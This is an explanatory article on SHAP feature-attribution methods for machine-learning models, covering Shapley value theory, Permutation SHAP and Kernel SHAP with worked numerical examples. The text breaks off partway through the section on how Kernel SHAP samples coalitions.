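# The SHAP explainers (Permutation, Kernel, Deep and Gradient SHAP) and their relation to DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

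## Shapley values and the explanation of a single prediction

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. A SHAP method divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is a Shapley value or an estimate of one. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several existing explanation methods under one definition and introduced the name SHAP.

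Exact Shapley values require too much computation for most models of practical size, so SHAP methods nearly always approximate them. One of these methods, Deep SHAP, builds on DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input through a neural network. Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that support a network's output, is less closely related to Shapley values than DeepLIFT is.

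### Feature attributions

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to one prediction. Suppose a linear model, the simplest case, predicts monthly rent as 300 plus 10 for every square metre of floor area. For a flat of 70 square metres, multiplying the coefficient by the value attributes 10 × 70 = 700 to floor area. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares the feature with a value of zero, which no real flat has. Compared with an average flat of 60 square metres, floor area contributes 10 × (70 − 60) = 100. Both figures are correct for their own comparison, and the attributions from every method described below also depend on what the input is compared with.

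The other difficulty is that features interact. In the rent model, a square metre adds 10 regardless of the flat's other features, but in most models that need explaining, a feature's effect depends on the others. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, raising the first from 0 to 3 changes nothing when the second is 0 but adds 3 when the second is 4. An attribution method therefore needs some rule for averaging the first input's contributions across values of the second.

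### The Shapley value

Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. Number the employees, or players, from 1 to $M$ and call the full set $N$. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them, and a value function $v$ gives the profit $v(S)$ for each coalition. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the profit changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these changes over all coalitions of the other players:

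$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights look arbitrary until the employees arrive one at a time. Let them come in random order, with all $M!$ orders equally likely, and credit each person with the rise or fall in profit at the moment of arrival. The average credit of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

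where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Counting the orders shows that both formulas give the same number. For a coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, the members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining players in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways after, so exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ orders. All of these orders credit $i$ with the same amount, because $v$ depends only on which players are present, not on the order in which they joined. Grouping the orders by coalition and dividing by $M!$ therefore turns the second formula into the first. With three players, the four coalitions that player 1 can join have weights 1/3 (empty), 1/6 (only player 2), 1/6 (only player 3) and 1/3 (both).

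In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) write the weight as $\frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}$. This can also be read as the probability of drawing a particular coalition by first choosing a size from 0 to $M-1$ with equal chance, then choosing a coalition of that size at random. There are many medium-sized coalitions, so each has a small weight. With ten players, the empty coalition has weight 1/10, while any particular coalition of five has weight 1/1260. Shapley (1967) similarly described the value, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

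### The SHAP definition

To carry this over to a model $f$ and an input $x$, let the features be the players. A coalition is now a subset of features that keep their actual values while the rest count as missing, and $v(S)$ is the model's output under those conditions. Lundberg and Lee encode a coalition as a vector $z'$ of zeros and ones, with 1 for a feature that is present, and treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, linear in these switches:

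$$e(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations take this form an additive feature attribution method. Six earlier methods qualify, including DeepLIFT and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one input. Since such different methods share the form, it does little to determine the numbers $\phi_i$, so Lundberg and Lee add three properties that these numbers should have.

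Local accuracy requires the explanation to reproduce the prediction: $\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)$, where $\phi_0=v(\varnothing)$ is the output with every feature missing. Usually $\phi_0$ is an average prediction, so the attributions sum to the prediction minus that average. This property is also called efficiency, completeness or summation-to-delta. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any feature missing from the original input, so it has no effect if the input is complete. Consistency requires that if feature $i$ contributes at least as much in model $f'$ as in model $f$, whichever other features are present, its attribution is at least as high for $f'$ as for $f$.

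The ordering form makes it easy to see that Shapley values have these properties. In any one order, each feature's credit is measured from the value reached by the previous feature, so the credits sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, and averaging over orders keeps that total. Consistency holds because raising every marginal contribution of a feature raises their average. No other additive explanation has all three properties, according to Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which is harder to prove.

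As stated in 2017, the theorem is false. Lundberg and Lee rely on a result that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two players who add the same amount to every coalition must receive the same share. They leave this condition out, arguing that consistency implies it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample with three features, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, found one with two. Suppose the output is 0 with no features present, 1 with either feature alone, and 3 with both. If we remove the features in a fixed order, feature 1 first, and credit each with the drop it causes, feature 1 gets 3 − 1 = 2 and feature 2 gets 1 − 0 = 1. These credits add up to 3, as local accuracy requires. They are also consistent, because each is a single marginal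 contribution and so rises if all of that feature's marginal contributions rise. But the features are interchangeable and receive unequal credits, whereas their Shapley values are 1.5 each.

In a bachelor thesis in mathematics at the University of Amsterdam, Van Batenburg traces the error to a step in the 2017 proof that swaps two features and so assumes symmetry, the equal treatment of interchangeable features. He proves the theorem with symmetry restored, restricted to features present in the input. He also corrects the weights in the 2017 formula. In his test case, with three features of which one is missing, the published weights yield attributions that sum to 1, where local accuracy requires 2. The Shapley value itself is unaffected, because symmetry is a mild requirement and adding it restores uniqueness.

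Lundberg and Lee also compared their definition with what people think is fair. In one experiment, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. They asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. The Shapley answer is 1 each, because a symptom adds 5 if it comes first and takes away 3 if it comes second. In a second experiment, 52 people divided the winnings of three men who were paid for the best of their three quiz scores. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is decent evidence for the averaging rule, though the samples were small and the problems were toy ones. The experiments don't address the harder question of what it means for a feature to be absent, because that was clear in both stories, where a patient without a fever, for example, has a normal temperature.

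### What the theorem leaves open

A trained model usually has no such natural state. It needs a full set of inputs, so somebody has to decide what replaces a missing one. The value function is the rule for that replacement, and the uniqueness theorem assumes it has already been chosen. Lundberg and Lee state that their result holds for one fixed way of turning coalitions into model inputs.

The simplest rule uses a reference, which is one input $r$ that stands for "feature absent". Other authors call it a baseline. To evaluate a coalition, take the features in $S$ from the actual input $x$, take the others from $r$, and run the model on the mixture. A single reference can be hard to justify, so most SHAP explainers average over a set of references $B$, the background data, which is often a sample of the training set. The result is the marginal expectation:

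$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r\in B} f\bigl(x_S,\,r_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $x_S$ holds the present features and $r_{\bar S}$ the replacements for the missing ones. The replacements all come from the same row of the background data, so the missing features keep their relations to each other but not to the present features. For example, an input may combine the adult height in $x_S$ with a small child's weight from the background row.

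Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values slightly differently, using the conditional expectation, which averages the model's output over the distribution of the missing features given the present ones. They then assumed that features are independent, which reduces the conditional expectation to the marginal one. Researchers still disagree about which expectation gives the better definition.

Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values of the marginal version equal the plain average of the Shapley values for each reference taken separately. This follows from linearity, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists among Shapley's original axioms along with efficiency and symmetry. Linearity means that the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game, and an average over references is such a sum, up to a constant factor. An explainer can therefore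 process the background data one row at a time and average the results.

Sundararajan and Najmi's conclusion that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless seems too strong. Once a value function is fixed, the repaired theorem still excludes many ways of dividing the output, such as crediting features in one arbitrary order. But the theorem doesn't determine which value function to use, because its axioms constrain how $\phi$ depends on $v$ but not how $v$ should depend on the model.

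### The cost of an exact answer

With $M$ features there are $2^M$ coalitions, since each feature is either in or out, and the exact formula requires the value of every one. The coefficient of $v(S)$ in $\phi_i$ is $(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|)!/M!$ if $i$ belongs to $S$, and $-|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$ if it does not. Neither is ever zero, so omitting even one coalition leaves an unknown term in every attribution.

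Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, which are easy to evaluate. Twenty features form 1,048,576, and with 100 rows of background data each coalition needs up to 100 runs of the model, so one explanation can take about 105 million runs. A 28-by-28 greyscale image with each pixel as a feature has roughly $10^{236}$ coalitions. Chen and colleagues note that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method for arbitrary models is very unlikely to exist.

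Knowing the model's structure can make the enumeration unnecessary. For a linear model under the marginal expectation, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its coefficient times $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the background average. The earlier figure of 100 for the flat was a Shapley value.

### ReLU, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a chain of simple steps, mostly weighted sums followed by a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its slope is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$.

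The gradient of a network's output contains a slope for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one pass from the output back to the inputs, multiplying the slopes of successive steps and adding the results where paths meet. The pass takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, however many inputs there are, which makes gradients attractive compared with evaluating $2^M$ coalitions. But gradients measure something different from Shapley values, as a small example shows.

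### A function small enough to check by hand

Take

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\min(x_1,x_2)-1\bigr)$$

and explain its output at the input (3, 2), with background data (0, 0) and (0, 4). The minimum is itself a piece of network, because $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. If $x_1$ is the larger number, the ReLU equals the excess and subtracting it leaves $x_2$. If not, the ReLU is 0 and $x_1$ remains. So $g$ is a network with two ReLUs, in which $x_1$ reaches the output by two routes.

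At (3, 2) the inner ReLU gives 1, the minimum is 2, and the output is 1. Both background inputs give an output of 0. The attributions must therefore sum to 1. With two features there are only four coalitions:

| Features present | Mixture with (0, 0) | Output | Mixture with (0, 4) | Output | Average, v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | (3, 0) | 0 | (3, 4) | 2 | 1 |
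| x2 | (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (3, 2) | 1 | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ comes first, $x_1$ raises the average output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the exact Shapley values are (1.0, 0.0).

The feature $x_2$ matters to $g$ even though its average value is zero. Against the reference (0, 0), neither feature changes the output alone, and whichever is added second gets the full credit of 1, so the values are (0.5, 0.5). Against (0, 4), $x_1$ alone raises the output to 2, because a second input of 4 does not limit the minimum. Adding $x_2 = 2$ then lowers the output to 1. Here $x_1$ contributes 2 when added first and 1 when added second, while $x_2$ contributes 0 when added first and −1 when added second, so the values are (1.5, −0.5). The average of the two pairs is (1.0, 0.0), as Merrick and Taly's result requires, with the 0.5 and −0.5 for $x_2$ cancelling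 out.

Merrick and Taly found the same cancellation in a model trained on real data. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, the average attribution to the hour of the day was only 3, against 47 for temperature. Yet the hour of the day had the largest attribution in absolute value for more than 60% of the references. They recommend looking at the spread of attributions across references before trusting the average.

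All three pairs of numbers for $g$ are correct Shapley values, each for its own value function, and each pair sums to 1. The theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

The gradient of $g$ at (3, 2) is (0, 1), the reverse of the SHAP answer. Because $x_2$ is the smaller input at that point, the output responds to slight changes in $x_2$ but not in $x_1$. Shapley values measure the effect of a larger change, in which $x_1$ drops from 3 to 0, its value in both background inputs. An explainer that computes Shapley values from gradients therefore has to use the background inputs too.

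### Four explainers

The SHAP library contains an ExactExplainer, which enumerates the coalitions and would handle $g$ instantly. For larger problems, SHAP's *API Reference* lists several approximations, four of which are covered here. PermutationExplainer and KernelExplainer work for any function because they only run the model on mixtures of the input and the background data and record the outputs. PermutationExplainer uses the ordering form with a limited number of feature orders. KernelExplainer fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a selection of coalitions. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when all coalitions are included.

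DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer use the model's internals. DeepExplainer is the library's version of Deep SHAP, which extends DeepLIFT to a set of background data. GradientExplainer computes expected gradients by averaging gradients at points between the references and the input, so it needs a model with usable gradients. Chen and colleagues describe a general trade-off between two kinds of method. Methods that only query the model are flexible, but their estimates vary with the random sample. Methods built for one type of model run much faster but depend on assumptions about its structure. Both kinds can be tested on the function $g$, for which the exact answer is (1.0, 0.0).

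## Permutation SHAP, an average over random feature orders

The ordering form of the Shapley value is an average over all $M!$ orders of the features, so it can be estimated from a random sample of orders. Permutation SHAP computes this estimate, using each sampled order both forwards and in reverse. For some models, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values.

### The algorithm

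To explain the prediction for an input $x$ with background data $B$:

1. Draw a random order of the features, with all orders equally likely.
2. Run the model on the unchanged background rows and average the outputs. This average is $v(\varnothing)$.
3. Set the first feature in the order to its actual value in every background row, run the model again, and credit the feature with the change in the average output.
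4. Do the same for the next feature, leaving the earlier ones at their actual values, and continue until every row equals $x$.
5. Go back to the unchanged background rows and repeat steps 3 and 4 in the reverse order.
6. Average the two credits of each feature.

These six steps make up one pass. Further passes use new random orders, and the final attribution is the average over all passes. If $\Delta_i(\pi)=v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))$ is the credit of feature $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $\pi'$ is the reverse of $\pi$, then $n$ passes give

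$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[\Delta_i(\pi_k)+\Delta_i(\pi'_k)\bigr]$$

The procedure saves model runs by using most coalition values twice, once as the "after" of one feature and once as the "before" of the next. The forward half of a pass needs $M+1$ coalitions, from the empty one to the full one. The reverse half starts and ends with the same two coalitions, so it adds only $M-1$, for a total of $2M$. SHAP's documentation for PermutationExplainer lists a slightly higher figure, $2(M+1)$, which counts both ends twice. With 20 features and 100 background rows, a pass uses 40 of the 1,048,576 coalitions and takes about 4,000 model runs. The explainer can skip a run if a feature has the same value in the background row as in the input, which often happens when the data is mostly zeros.

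The R function *permshap* produces the same credits by starting with every feature present, removing the features one at a time, then adding them back in the same order. Removing features 1, 2 and 3 in turn gives the same coalitions as adding 3, 2 and 1, and the drop at each removal equals the rise at the matching addition.

For the running example $g$, at (3, 2) with background data (0, 0) and (0, 4), there are only two orders. The credits for $(x_1, x_2)$ are:

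| Order | Against (0, 0) | Against (0, 4) | Average over the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| x2, then x1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Average of both orders | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |

Averaged over the two references, each order gives the exact answer (1.0, 0.0), but only because its errors for the two references happen to cancel. For either reference alone, the two orders disagree, and only their average is correct. With two features, a pass visits all four coalitions, so it saves no computation over the exact calculation.

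### Earlier sampling methods

The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro, Gómez and Tejada with first proposing, in 2009, to sample orders for cooperative games in general. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to individual predictions in 2010 and developed it further in 2014. Their method, IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation), handles one feature at a time, with separate draws for each. The course notes *SHAP Computation* explain that it draws a random order, includes the features that come before the chosen one, records the change when the chosen feature is added, and averages the changes over many draws.

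The SHAP library contains an extension of IME called SamplingExplainer. Unlike PermutationExplainer, it estimates each feature separately, so it cannot reuse a coalition value computed for one feature when it estimates the next. However, it can give more draws to features whose contributions vary widely and few to features that hardly matter. SamplingExplainer also draws rows from the background data, whereas PermutationExplainer runs the model on all of them at every step. SHAP therefore recommends SamplingExplainer for large background sets, up to the whole training set. Its default budget is $2M+2048$ model evaluations per prediction, or 2,088 for 20 features, regardless of the number of background rows.

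Merrick and Taly point out that the original IME papers don't make clear whether replacement values should be drawn from the data distribution or from a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. SHAP's version of IME draws them from the background data, so it estimates the marginal expectation, as PermutationExplainer does.

### Why the attributions always add up

As with exact Shapley values, the credits along any one order sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ because the intermediate values cancel. Local accuracy therefore holds after any number of passes, and would hold even for a single order without its reverse.

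This also means that a correct total isn't evidence that the explainer has sampled enough orders. SamplingExplainer's totals aren't automatically correct, because it measures each feature's changes along different orders and the intermediate values don't cancel. SHAP still guarantees exact totals for it, which requires adjusting the separate estimates.

### Why one pass is exact for pairwise interactions

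Suppose that features interact at most in pairs, so that the value function has the form

$$v(S)=c+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}b_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the effect of feature $i$ on its own, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect when $i$ and $j$ are both present. In any order, the extra effect $b_{ij}$ goes to whichever of the two features arrives second. The credit of feature $i$ is therefore $a_i$ plus the terms $b_{ij}$ for all features $j$ ahead of it. In the reverse order, the features that were behind $i$ are now ahead, so its credit is $a_i$ plus the terms $b_{ij}$ for exactly those features. Each other feature is ahead of $i$ in one of the two orders, so the average is

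$$\frac{\Delta_i(\pi)+\Delta_i(\pi')}{2}=a_i+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}b_{ij}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the order $\pi$, so every order paired with its reverse gives the same number. The Shapley value is the average over all $M!$ orders, so it equals this number too.

SHAP's documentation contained this claim for years without a proof. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) found no proof in the literature and gave one along these lines in *Shapley Values*. They also proved a similar result for Kernel SHAP. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that result by showing that regression on paired coalitions implicitly fits the pairwise terms.

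Under the marginal expectation, the condition holds for any model that is a sum of functions of at most two features each, such as an ensemble of decision trees with at most two splits on any path. Because $g$ has only two features, a single pass is exact for it with any background data. Exactness also depends on the output scale. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds, so one pass explains the log-odds exactly, but converting log-odds to probabilities generally creates interactions among all the features.

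### Where one pass fails

The product $f=x_1x_2x_3$, explained at (1, 1, 1) with reference (0, 0, 0), has a three-way interaction. The output stays at 0 until all three features are present, so the last one added gets all the credit. The order 1, 2, 3 gives attributions (0, 0, 1) and the reverse gives (1, 0, 0), so the average is (1/2, 0, 1/2). These attributions sum to 1, but the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each because the three features are interchangeable. Feature 2 gets 0 because it is in the middle of both orders.

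The other two pairs of an order and its reverse have feature 1 or feature 3 in the middle. They give (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), respectively, and averaging all three pairs gives each feature 1/3. With more features, there are far too many pairs to evaluate, so the explainer relies on random sampling to even out the positions.

A three-way interaction doesn't spoil the estimates for features outside it. Mayer and Wüthrich built a five-feature example in which features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and features 3, 4 and 5 interact in a more complicated way among themselves. A single pass gave:

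| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| Estimate from one pass | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

The first two estimates are exact. The estimate for feature 4 is more than twice its true value, but the estimates for features 3 to 5 add up to 0.272, which is correct. When a model is a sum of parts that share no features, switching on a feature changes only its own part, so the changes within each part add up to that part's total change. Mayer and Wüthrich call this additive recovery and show that Kernel SHAP lacks it. For such a model, one pass is enough to divide the output correctly among the parts, and further passes only improve the division within them.

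Nobody knows in advance which interactions a complex model contains, but running two passes with different feature orders is a quick check. If the attributions differ by more than rounding error, the model has interactions among three or more features. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, since two orders can agree by chance.

### How fast the error falls

The passes are independent draws, so the central limit theorem applies. After $n$ passes, the error in a feature's attribution is approximately normal with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate from one pass. Halving the standard deviation of the error takes four times as many passes.

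For the three-way product, one pass gives a feature 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so $\sigma$ is about 0.24. The true value is 0.333, and the typical error is 0.075 after 10 passes and 0.024 after 100. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 556 passes, far more than a function with eight coalitions should need, which shows how slowly random sampling converges.

Mayer and Wüthrich found that the formula closely predicted the spread of simulated estimates for functions of four and ten features, using at least 256 passes. The ten-feature test is more informative about realistic use, because ten features have 3.6 million possible orders and four have only 24. The older interface of PermutationExplainer uses 10 passes by default, far fewer than they tested, and with so few I don't expect the normal approximation to be reliable for a model with strong high-order interactions.

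In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Maleki and colleagues derived guarantees that don't rely on the normal approximation. They used Chebyshev's inequality, which needs the variance of a feature's contributions, and Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only their range. Suppose we want the estimate for one feature of the product to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability, using single orders without their reverses. Chebyshev's inequality requires 1,778 orders and Hoeffding's requires 738, but 342 should be enough according to the central limit theorem. *Confounder Analysis in Measuring Representation in Product Funnels* (2022) uses the central limit theorem to choose the sample size in this way.

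With reverses, the same calculation gives 86 passes, or 172 orders, about half as many. A feature that comes late in one order comes early in the reverse, so if its contribution grows with the number of features already present, a high credit offsets a low one. Pairing doesn't help with every function. If each of three features adds 1 when it arrives first or last and nothing when it arrives in the middle, the reverse order repeats the credits of the forward order, and the extra model runs add no information.

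### Choosing the orders more carefully

Random sampling also wastes passes on repeats. In the three-way product, three passes are exact if each feature is in the middle once, but three random passes have only a 2/9 chance of meeting this condition. Choosing the orders so that they do would remove the error.

Mitchell and colleagues developed ways to do this for larger numbers of features in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021). One approach measures the similarity between two orders with the Mallows kernel, which falls as the orders place more pairs of features in a different relative order. It then selects orders that together represent the full set of orders well.

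Their other approach, as *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes it, is to map the orders of $d$ features to points on a sphere in $d-1$ dimensions and look for points that cover the sphere evenly. One algorithm uses the Gram–Schmidt process, which constructs perpendicular directions, and the other uses Sobol sequences, which fill a space more evenly than random numbers do. Reversing an order moves its point to the opposite side of the sphere, so the forward and reverse pairing in Permutation SHAP is a simple version of the same idea.

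Stratified sampling, which Maleki and colleagues also studied, groups a feature's contributions by the number of features already present and samples each group separately. For the product, every contribution within a group is the same, so one sample from each group gives the exact Shapley value. But sampling each feature separately gives up the telescoping sum and the reuse of coalition values.

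### Defaults and the smallest budget

According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notebook, the Permutation explainer is the library's default model-agnostic method for tabular data with too many features for ExactExplainer. The notebook says it is the default because it reuses model evaluations efficiently and, unlike KernelExplainer, has no regularization setting to tune. The general `Explainer` class chooses a method automatically, based on the model and on how the user replaces missing features. In an older copy of the selection code, SHAP's *_explainer.py*, the class first checks for a method specific to the model, such as those for linear models and trees. If there is none, it enumerates all coalitions for up to 10 features and uses permutations for more, though the threshold may differ in the current release.

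The `max_evals` setting limits how many coalitions the explainer evaluates. ModelOriented, which publishes *permshap*, counts $2M+1$ evaluations per pass for $M$ features, including the return to the starting point. With a lower limit, the explainer can't finish one pass, so the practical minimum is 41 for 20 features and 1,569 for a 28-by-28 image with each pixel as a feature. The R version also reports standard errors and can stop once they are small enough, which is useful because the method's accuracy depends so much on the model.

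### Permutation feature importance

Permutation feature importance has a similar name but measures something different. SAP's *Permutation Feature Importance* defines it as the decrease in a model's score when one feature's values are shuffled across the rows of a dataset. Computing the score requires the true outcomes, and the result is one number per feature for the whole dataset. Permutation SHAP instead rearranges the order in which features enter, needs no outcomes, and explains one prediction at a time.

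Permutation SHAP and permutation feature importance can disagree completely. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, but the true outcome has nothing to do with $x_1$. Permutation SHAP attributes every prediction entirely to $x_1$, since nothing else affects the output. But shuffling $x_1$ leaves the expected score unchanged, because the predictions were already no better than chance, so its permutation importance is about zero. Averaging absolute SHAP values over a dataset doesn't remove the difference. *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance* reports that the resulting rankings often differ in practice, and that some of the features that matter most to the score rank low by SHAP value.

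## Kernel SHAP, a weighted regression over feature subsets

Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for a selection of coalitions and uses the coefficients as attributions.

### From LIME to the Shapley kernel

Kernel SHAP is a modification of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME switches parts of an input off at random, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple model to the results. In a text the parts are words. In an image they are patches of pixels, and LIME fills a missing patch with the average of its neighbours. Lundberg and Lee write the fit as

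$$\min_{e}\; L(f,e,\pi)+\Omega(e)$$

where $L$ is the error of the simple model $e$ on the variants, $\pi$ is the weight of each variant, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. LIME gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original input. Its designers chose the weights and the penalty by judgement, and with their choices the coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

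The running example $g$ shows how local accuracy can fail. With (0, 0) as the only reference, the output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weight halves with each missing feature, so that the complete input has weight 1, the two variants with one feature missing have weight 1/2 each, and the variant with both missing has weight 1/4. The best linear fit is then $-\tfrac49+\tfrac23z_1+\tfrac23z_2$. It predicts 8/9 for the complete input, where the true output is 1. The attributions sum to 4/3, although the output rises by only 1.

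Lundberg and Lee found the weights that avoid this problem. With squared error and no penalty, the regression returns the Shapley values if a coalition of size $s$ has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

This is the Shapley kernel. Unlike LIME's weights, it is symmetric, so a coalition with only one feature present gets the same weight as one with only one feature missing. Medium-sized coalitions get the least weight. With ten features, a coalition of size 1 or 9 has weight 1/10, and a coalition of size 5 has weight 1/700.

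For the empty and the full coalition, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error at these two points would make the total error infinite, so the fitted model has to match both outputs exactly. The infinite weights therefore amount to two constraints, $\phi_0=v(\varnothing)$ and $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, and the second of these is local accuracy. What remains is to minimise

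$$\sum_{0<|S|<M}\pi(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2$$

over all attributions with the required sum. A program can use the constraints to eliminate two unknowns before solving. Alternatively, it can replace the infinite weights with a large number such as a million, an option that Olsen and Jullum (2024) mention in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*.

The connection between Shapley values and least squares is older than SHAP. Charnes, Golany and colleagues published an equivalent constrained minimisation in econometrics in 1988. Lundberg and Lee credit this work in a footnote, saying they came across it while preparing their own paper.

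### Why the regression returns Shapley values

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a short proof using projection matrices. A more elementary argument compares two features at a time.

At the minimum, the derivatives of the objective with respect to the attributions must all be equal, because the constraint fixes only their sum. For every feature $i$, this means that

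$$\sum_{S\ni i}\pi(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{k\in S}\phi_k\Bigr]=\lambda$$

with the same number $\lambda$ for all features. Here $S$ runs over the partial coalitions that contain $i$. Now subtract the equation for feature $j$ from the one for feature $i$. Coalitions that contain both features cancel, and so do the attributions of all other features. The difference $\phi_i-\phi_j$ remains, multiplied by the total weight of the coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$.

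The kernel makes this total simple. There are $\binom{M-2}{s-1}$ such coalitions of size $s$, and multiplying this number by $\pi(s)$ gives $1/M$ for every size. With $M-1$ sizes, the total is $(M-1)/M$, and dividing by it leaves

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same pairwise differences and the same sum, so they are equal.

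### Two worked examples

The three-way product $x_1x_2x_3$, for which one pass of Permutation SHAP gave a wrong answer, has six partial coalitions, three of size 1 and three of size 2. The kernel gives each of them the weight 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3. The output is 0 for all six, so the regression minimises

$$\tfrac13\bigl[\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2+\phi_3^2+(\phi_1+\phi_2)^2+(\phi_1+\phi_3)^2+(\phi_2+\phi_3)^2\bigr]$$

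with $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3=1$. Each sum of two attributions is 1 minus the third, which reduces the bracket to $2(\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2+\phi_3^2)+1$. This is smallest when the three attributions are equal, so each is 1/3, the exact Shapley value.

The linear model nevertheless fits the product badly. It predicts 1/3 when one feature is present and 2/3 when two are, but the true output is 0 in both cases. The regression still gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition. If it includes only a sample, the poor fit makes the result depend on which coalitions were sampled.

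For the running example at (3, 2), the coalition values averaged over both references are 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for $x_1$ alone, 0 for $x_2$ alone, and 1 for both. The kernel gives each single-feature coalition the weight 1/2. The regression minimises $\tfrac12(\phi_1-1)^2+\tfrac12\phi_2^2$ subject to $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$. Both squares are zero at $(\phi_1, \phi_2) = (1.0, 0.0)$, the exact Shapley values.

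### Which coalitions the explainer evaluates

With many features, Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. In the basic scheme, it draws coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel and fits them with equal weight, because the kernel already determines how often each one appears. To draw a coalition, it picks a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(M-s))$, where $M$ is the number of features, then picks that many features at random. With 20 features, 30% of the draws have size 1 or 19, although only 40 coalitions have these sizes.

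Most of those draws would be repeats. The SHAP library therefore includes all coalitions of a given size if the budget allows, starting with the smallest and largest sizes. *PolySHAP* includes all coalitions of a given size when the expected number of draws of that size exceeds the number of such coalitions.

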